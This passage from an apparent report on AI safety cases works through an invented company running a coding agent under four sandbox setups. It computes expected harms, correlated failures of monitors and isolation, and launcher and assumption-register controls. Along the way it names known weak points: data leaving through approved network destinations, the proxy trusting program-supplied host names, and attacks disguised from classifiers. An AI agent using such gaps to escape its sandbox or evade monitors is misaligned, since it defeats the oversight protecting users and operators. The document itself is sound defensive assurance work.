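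Bloomfield (2026) writes in *Understanding* that AI tools could make the problem worse by producing coherent safety cases faster than anyone can understand them. People often believe they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. A tool that speeds up the writing but leaves reviewers less able to challenge the argument may therefore do more harm than good.

Bloomfield proposes making understanding part of what reviewers assess. An "Understanding Basis" explains why the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. In a "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker sets out what they understand, with evidence, and what they don't. Bloomfield describes this work as preliminary.

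Barrett and colleagues devised tests for RobotCorp to go with these statements. In one, the decision-maker must explain the oversight argument without notes to someone who doesn't know it. In another, an expert plants an error in the safety case for the decision-maker to find. In a third, the decision-maker must predict in writing what would follow if one of the controls proved unreliable, and the expert then reveals the answer.

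The two extra documents could become just more paperwork, especially if an AI tool can draft them. The tests are a better safeguard than the documents, because a fluent statement won't help somebody who can't find the planted error. But nobody in the trial took the tests, so there is no evidence yet that they distinguish real understanding from familiarity. The trial also involved no real company, and Bloomfield, who devised the method, co-wrote the study.

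Writing the statements did expose one important gap. The researcher responsible for describing the decision reported having no understanding of how the team had derived the 1 in 10,000 limit, and noted that the decision depended on it. Under the study's rules, the decision-maker must resolve such a gap, justify relying on somebody who does understand, or not decide. There was nobody to rely on because, according to the team's list of open problems, the limit had no derivation.

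## A worked safety case for one agent on four platforms

RobotCorp's team made a safety case for one agent in one setting. A company that runs the same agent on several kinds of machine must also decide how to combine the arguments for each. The example in this section is an invented software company whose programmers use one coding agent on four platforms. All numbers about the company are invented, and findings from real studies are attributed to their sources.

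| Platform | Isolation | Share of harmful attempts in which isolation fails (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cloud virtual machine whose commands have no internet access | 0.001 |
| B | Laptop whose operating system enforces limits on writing and on the network | 0.05 |
| C | Laptop that enforces write limits, but whose network limits a program can ignore | 0.5 |
| D | Laptop with no sandbox | 1 |

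On A, the agent program runs outside the virtual machine and sends commands into it, so the agent can still reach its model. The three laptops resemble setups of Codex and Claude Code described earlier.

Isolation fails when a harmful action gets past the limits because of a flaw, a wrong setting or a permitted destination. The figure for C would make sense if half the attempts tried to destroy files, which the write limits prevent, and the other half tried to send data out, which no enforced limit prevents.

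### Expected harms on each platform

The company counts a serious harm when the agent destroys work that nobody can restore or sends confidential data to an outsider. Its board accepts an average of 0.1 serious harms a year, or one a decade. The expected number is:

*H* = *N* × *a* × *i* × *m*

Here *N* is the number of sessions a year, *a* is the chance that a session contains a harmful attempt, *i* is the chance that isolation fails, and *m* is the chance that the other checks miss the attempt. With 1,000,000 sessions and a harmful attempt in 1 of 100,000, the company expects 10 attempts a year. The other checks, such as a classifier that reviews commands, miss 0.2 of them. If all the sessions ran on one platform, the results would be:

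| Platform | Calculation | Expected harms a year | Within the limit of 0.1? | Highest miss rate that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 0.001 × 0.2 | 0.002 | Yes | Any |
| B | 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes, with no margin | 0.2 |
| C | 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 1 | No | 0.02 |
| D | 10 × 1 × 0.2 | 2 | No | 0.01 |

Platform A would pass even if the other checks missed everything, since 10 × 0.001 is 0.01. Platforms C and D need much better checks than the company has. To show a miss rate of at most 0.02 with 95% confidence, testers would have to plant about 150 harmful commands and see the checks catch every one. For 0.01, they would need about 300.

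Stricter checks also stop more harmless work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes how to set a monitor's alarm threshold so that an upper confidence bound on its missed detections stays below a chosen level. It reports that setting this level low made false alarms correspondingly common. If a monitor strict enough for D wrongly stopped 1% of sessions, the company's programmers would face 10,000 false alarms a year for 10 real attempts.

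### When isolation and the checks fail together

The formula is correct only if *m* is the miss rate among attempts where isolation has failed. Testers are more likely to measure the miss rate across all attempts, and the two may differ. For instance, an attacker skilled enough to get around a sandbox may also be good at disguising commands from a classifier.

If the checks miss 0.6 of attempts when isolation has failed, B's expected harms rise to 10 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.3, three times the limit. The overall miss rate would still be 0.2 if the checks missed about 0.18 of the other attempts, because isolation fails in only 1 attempt in 20.

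Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general formula for two checks that miss the same fault. Applied to isolation and the other checks, it is:

P(both fail) = *im* + ρ√(*i*(1 − *i*)*m*(1 − *m*))

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent. On B, a correlation of only about 0.23 would triple the expected harms. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the extremes with ten protections that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the protections add nothing.

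The same problem arises if the company adds a second AI reviewer to help C. If the new reviewer misses 0.1 of harmful commands, and its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of harmful commands would get past both, which is the rate C needs. But Ghanem and colleagues cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, about 0.07 of harmful commands would get past both reviewers, and the expected number of harms on C would be 0.36 a year. The judges in that study rated text, not commands, so the figure is only a rough guide.

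A shared cause of failure matters most where the calculated risk is very low. Suppose that in 1 of 500 attempts on A, an attacker had a stolen administrator account that could both open the virtual machine's network and switch off the other checks. A's expected harms would rise from 0.002 to about 0.022, with nearly all of the new total coming from the stolen account. A would still pass, but the company would be wrong to report 0.002. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) makes the same point about protective barriers at the Large Hadron Collider, where a small common cause can account for most of the chance that two barriers fail together.

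Using the same miss rate on every platform probably underestimates D's. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares the software frameworks that run agents. Every framework with container isolation also had a policy engine, which checks actions against rules, while only 23% of the others had one. Frameworks that ran tools directly on the host more often relied on light checks such as asking the user to confirm.

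### A fleet with two kinds of laptop

Now suppose that 90% of the million sessions run on B and 10% on D. The company expects nine attempts on B, which cause 9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.09 harms, and one attempt on D, which causes 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The total is 0.29, almost three times the limit.

The company would exceed its limit even if the safety case for B were correct. D runs a tenth of the sessions but accounts for more than two-thirds of the expected harm. If the other sessions ran on A instead of B, the company could run about 4.9% of sessions on D before reaching the limit. To stay below that share, it would have to know how many sessions run on D, including any on machines missing from its inventory.

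### Three ways to organise the case

The company could write one argument for the weakest platform and use it everywhere. Nobody would need to know where a session was running, and the argument would still hold if a sandbox failed, because it doesn't rely on isolation. But the company would have to show a miss rate of 0.01 even for sessions on A, which passes with no other checks. If it removed tools to make D safe instead, programmers on A would lose tools they could use safely. A single argument is suitable when the weakest platform is nearly as good as the rest, or when the company can't tell its platforms apart.

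*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a rule that helps to decide when this caution is necessary. Under this rule, a deployment claim can be only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. The evidence about D therefore limits a claim about all four platforms, but not a claim about A alone, which doesn't need that evidence.

With a separate case for each platform, each author can use the best argument available for that platform, and a failure on one platform doesn't invalidate the other cases. This suits platforms with different owners or regulators. But if the model changes monthly and each platform's operating system changes quarterly, staff have to make 64 revisions a year across the four cases, often repeating the same work, and copies of the same claim may become inconsistent.

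Separate cases can also miss harm that crosses between platforms. An agent on A might leave a harmful script in a project, and a programmer might later run the script on D. Sakharov argues that safety at the accelerator depends on transitions between operating states as well as on the states themselves. Moving a project from A to D is a similar transition, and neither platform's case necessarily covers it.

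A shared core with a module for each platform avoids much of the repetition. The core contains the claims about the model, the checks and the total risk, while each module covers one platform's isolation. With this structure, the same changes would need 28 revisions a year. Testers would still have to repeat escape tests on every platform after a model update. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), engineers can reuse a module without verifying it again as long as its assumptions stay the same.

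This structure requires the company to work on the connections between the core and the modules, since each module's context has to match the core's, as in the avionics contracts. An error in the core also affects every platform. The core must leave out any claim that varies by platform, such as a miss rate that is higher on D. The structure suits one agent that changes often and runs on several platforms under one owner.

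Even modules become hard to manage if there are many settings. Ten settings that can each be on or off produce up to 1,024 configurations. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to write one case for a whole family of products, marking each part with the products it applies to. Software can then extract the case for one product and work out which products a change affects. The extracted case must match the one engineers would have produced for that product alone. The paper demonstrates the method on a family of medical devices. With only four platforms, the company can write its modules by hand.

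### Choices for the two weak laptops

C and D fail, so the company has to change something before it can include them. It has four main options:

| Option | What would bring C within the limit | What would bring D within the limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen isolation | A firewall rule that makes it equivalent to B | A sandbox and firewall rule that make it equivalent to B | Administrators' time |
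| Remove tools or credentials | At most 1 attempt in 10 can still do serious harm | At most 1 attempt in 20 can still do serious harm | A less useful agent |
| Require approval | People catch 90% of what the other checks miss | People catch 95% of what the other checks miss | Interruptions |
| Refuse to run | No further change | No further change | Lost work |

Strengthening isolation is the best option where administrators can do it, because it doesn't require anyone to judge commands. But some laptops may not support the necessary sandbox.

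Removing credentials helps because an agent can't misuse a password it can't find. On D, the company would have to remove the password from the laptop, not just from the agent's settings, because the agent's commands can read any file the user can. A more drastic measure is to let the agent propose commands but not run them.

Approval is unlikely to be enough, although it looks like the easiest option. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. At that rate, approval would reduce D's expected harms from 2 to 1.9.

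Refusing to run removes the risk only if programmers can't get around the refusal. Claude Code, for example, can enforce its built-in command sandbox, but it can't require programmers to use a container or virtual machine. Anthropic tells companies that want to require one to use device management or lists of permitted software to prevent installation outside it. A company that blocks the agent should offer a good alternative, or its programmers may switch to an agent that the safety case doesn't cover.

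The invented company adds the firewall rule to its C laptops, which turns them into B laptops. It blocks the agent on D and gives the programmers who used D access to A. It then expects 300,000 sessions a year on A and 700,000 on B. The total expected harms are 0.0006 + 0.07, or about 0.071 a year.

### Checking the platform before work starts

This total is valid only if the sessions actually have the protections of A and B. Suppose the sandbox fails to start in 1% of sessions on a B laptop. If the agent runs anyway, those sessions have no more protection than on D. For a million sessions, the expected harms become 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.119, which is over the limit. If the agent refuses to start, the expected harms are 0.099. The company has to check what the agent does by default when the sandbox fails to start. Anthropic's Claude Code runs without isolation by default in that case.

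The company's agent starts through a launcher, a separate program that the agent can't modify. The launcher reads the operating system's version, tries a forbidden write and a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox, and compares the results with the modules. If no module matches or a test doesn't finish, the launcher doesn't start the agent. The user can't override this, because users facing a deadline are the most likely to want to skip the check.

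For the cloud virtual machine, the company can use a stronger check called remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of the software it is running and another computer verifies it. Ciliberto and colleagues have both parties to an agent's contract complete this check before signing it.

One check at the start can't cover a long session. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, describes a "runtime admission" step that allows, restricts, denies or escalates each request, and requires continued monitoring of the underlying assumptions after that step. The launcher therefore repeats its tests whenever the laptop wakes, changes network or loads new settings. The framework also requires any reduced mode to have its own explicit limits. This agent's reduced mode is "propose-only", which means it can suggest commands but can't run them.

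### The safety case

The company can now write the case as a shared core with modules.

- **Top claim:** Over the next 12 months, the expected number of serious harms from the coding agent is at most 0.1.
- **Context:** Version 7 of the agent, with up to 300,000 sessions on A and 700,000 on B.
- **Coverage:** Every session runs on exactly one of these platforms. The evidence is a match between the model supplier's usage records and the launcher's session records.
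- **Attempts:** At most 1 session in 100,000 contains a harmful attempt. The evidence is a count from earlier sessions, including attempts that the sandbox blocked.
- **Checks:** When isolation has failed, the other checks miss at most 0.28 of harmful attempts. The evidence is a test with planted commands.
- **Transfer:** Nobody runs the agent's code outside A or B until another programmer has reviewed it. The evidence is a set of failed attempts to bypass the review.
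- **Module A:** Isolation fails in at most 0.001 of harmful attempts.
- **Module B:** Isolation fails in at most 0.05 of harmful attempts.
- **Argument:** The company expects three attempts on A and seven on B, so the expected harms are at most (3 × 0.001 + 7 × 0.05) × 0.28, or about 0.099.

The coverage claim lets the company add the two platforms' risks. In Murphy and colleagues' mathematical version of the same requirement, the parts must together include every member of the whole. They must also not overlap, or the company would count some sessions twice.

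To test the claim about checks, testers switch off the sandbox on a disposable machine and plant 200 harmful commands. If the checks miss 40, the estimated miss rate is 0.2, and the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.25. With 10 misses out of 50 commands, the estimate would be the same, but the upper bound would be about 0.32, which is too high. The testers should include commands from attacks that have escaped real sandboxes, because those may be harder to recognise.

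Each module also has to provide the same four guarantees. Three follow AISI's division of isolation into tools, host and network, and the fourth concerns starting safely. The table keeps C and D to show why the company excluded them.

| Guarantee | Evidence on A | Evidence on B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: the agent has only the listed tools and credentials | Search of the virtual machine's disk | Search of every file the agent can read | Same search as B | Same search as B |
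| Host: commands change only the project's files | Escape tests inside the virtual machine | Forbidden writes on each laptop, and escape tests on each system version | Same tests as B | False |
| Network: commands reach only approved destinations | Connection attempts with every credential in the machine | A check of the firewall rule, and connection attempts that ignore network settings | False | False |
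| Start: the agent runs only if the other guarantees hold | Remote attestation and the launcher's tests | A start with the sandbox deliberately disabled | The launcher refuses | The launcher refuses |

Singh and colleagues propose a rule that good evidence for one guarantee can't make up for missing evidence for another, so excellent tests of C's write limits don't support a claim that the agent can't leak data.

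The company could claim a higher failure rate for A, which would take less evidence to support. Testers would need about 3,000 unsuccessful escape attempts to show a failure rate of 0.001 with 95% confidence, but only about 300 to show 0.01. With 0.01 for A and the measured bound of 0.25 on missed attempts, the total would be (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.05) × 0.25 = 0.095, still within the limit.

### The assumption register

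The case will stay valid only if somebody keeps checking its assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires a record of each monitored assumption, including the signal used to test it, how often it is tested, the threshold for failure, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve it. The company's register also lists the platforms and supporting evidence for each assumption. All entries are invented for this example.

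| Assumption | Platforms | Owner | Evidence | Check and interval | Invalidating condition | Action and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is the version that staff tested | A, B | AI tools team | Test results for that version | Record the version at every start | The supplier introduces a new model | Switch to propose-only at once; repeat the tests within 5 working days |
| The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits | B | Laptop administrators | Forbidden actions and escape tests fail | Test forbidden actions at every start | An operating-system update | Stop the agent on updated laptops at once; finish escape tests within 2 working days |
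| The network allowlist contains only reviewed destinations | B | Security team | A review of what a program could upload to each | Compare with the approved list at every start | Any change to the list | Restore the approved list within 1 hour; review sessions since the change within 1 day |
| The sandbox is active before the first command | B | Laptop administrators | The agent exits when testers disable the sandbox | Test at every start and after waking | The sandbox fails to start | Exit at once; move the user to A the same day |
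| The virtual machine has no internet connection | A | Cloud team | Connection attempts fail | Test at every start | An attempt succeeds | Shut down the machine at once; test the others within 1 hour |
| Every session runs on A or B | All | Head of software | The supplier's and launcher's records match | Compare daily | A session on an unlisted platform | Cancel its access key within 1 hour; review its sessions within 2 days |
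| The other checks miss at most 0.28 of attempts when isolation fails | A, B | Security testers | 200 planted commands | Repeat quarterly and after any change to the model or checks | The upper bound exceeds 0.28 | Move unattended work from B to A within 1 day |
| There are at most 10 harmful attempts a year | A, B | Risk manager | A count of blocked and successful attempts | Count weekly | Seven attempts in one quarter | Recalculate the risk within 1 week |

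The threshold of seven attempts in the last row separates a real increase from bad luck. If the true average were 10 a year, only about 1.4% of quarters would have seven or more.

A person needs to review the allowlist because testing whether forbidden addresses are blocked wouldn't reveal the weakness found in Cowork, where files could leave through an approved destination. Anthropic also warns that the built-in proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks connections based on the host name a program supplies, without inspecting encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

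### An operating-system update

Suppose an update reaches 200 of the company's 1,000 B laptops on a Tuesday night.

1. On Wednesday morning, the launcher finds a system version that module B doesn't list. It refuses to start the agent and alerts the laptop administrators.
2. The administrators pause the update on the other 800 laptops. Programmers with updated laptops work on A for the day.
3. Testers try the forbidden actions on an updated laptop. The sandbox blocks the writes, but a connection succeeds because the update has removed the firewall rule.
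4. The administrators restore the rule on all 200 laptops, and the testers repeat the forbidden actions and escape tests. They finish on Thursday afternoon, within the two-day deadline.
5. The owner of module B adds the new version and its test results. The launcher then allows the agent to start on the updated laptops.

The core and module A don't change. The old evidence for B still applies to the 800 laptops with the previous version. The administrators can now update those laptops too, provided they restore the firewall rule.

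Without the launcher's check, the 200 laptops would have become C laptops without anyone knowing. Together they run about 560 sessions a day, so at the invented rates the company could have continued for nearly 60 working days before using up its remaining allowance. The two-day deadline is much shorter because the attempt rate might rise. An attacker who learned that an update had opened the network could cause many attempts within hours.

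### Whether guesses can decide anything

A sceptic could object that these probabilities are guesses, because nobody has a long record of harmful attempts by this agent. Multiplying uncertain numbers can also make the result look far more precise than it is. The board's limit also needs a justification, which RobotCorp's limit lacked.

Engineers have faced this objection before. In *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, Apostolakis (2003) replies that responsible organisations never decide from the numbers alone. They keep their traditional safety requirements and use the numbers to learn how a system can fail and which failures matter most. Experienced analysts are also more suspicious of lower reported probabilities.

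Apostolakis gives the example of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. A traditional analysis found 313 failure scenarios and put 106 on a list of critical items. A quantitative study then attributed 99% of the chance of losing the crew or vehicle to just 20 scenarios, two of which weren't on the list. Even if the study's probabilities were rough, the ranking gave engineers a much better idea of where to work.

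The coding agent's numbers likewise let the company accept A and reject D without knowing the attempt rate precisely. The same rate applies to all four platforms, so it can't change their order. A passes even if attempts are 50 times as common as the company thinks. It also passes however closely failures of isolation and the checks are related, because the two can't fail together more often than isolation fails. D fails unless attempts are at least 20 times rarer than the company thinks.

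These conclusions depend on a bound for how often A's isolation fails, and such bounds are hard to justify for software. Apostolakis lists software failures among the things that quantitative assessment handled badly, and praises analysts for not giving software failure rates based on dubious assumptions. Escape tests provide some evidence, but only about the attacks that testers tried. An independent review would help if the reviewers could tell a careful estimate from a careless one.

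The guesses matter most for B, because a modest error could put it on either side of the limit. The company can collect more evidence about B or depend on it less. If the company moved half of B's sessions to A, the expected harms would fall from about 0.071 to 0.036, and it would stay within its limit even if the true risk were two and a half times its estimate.
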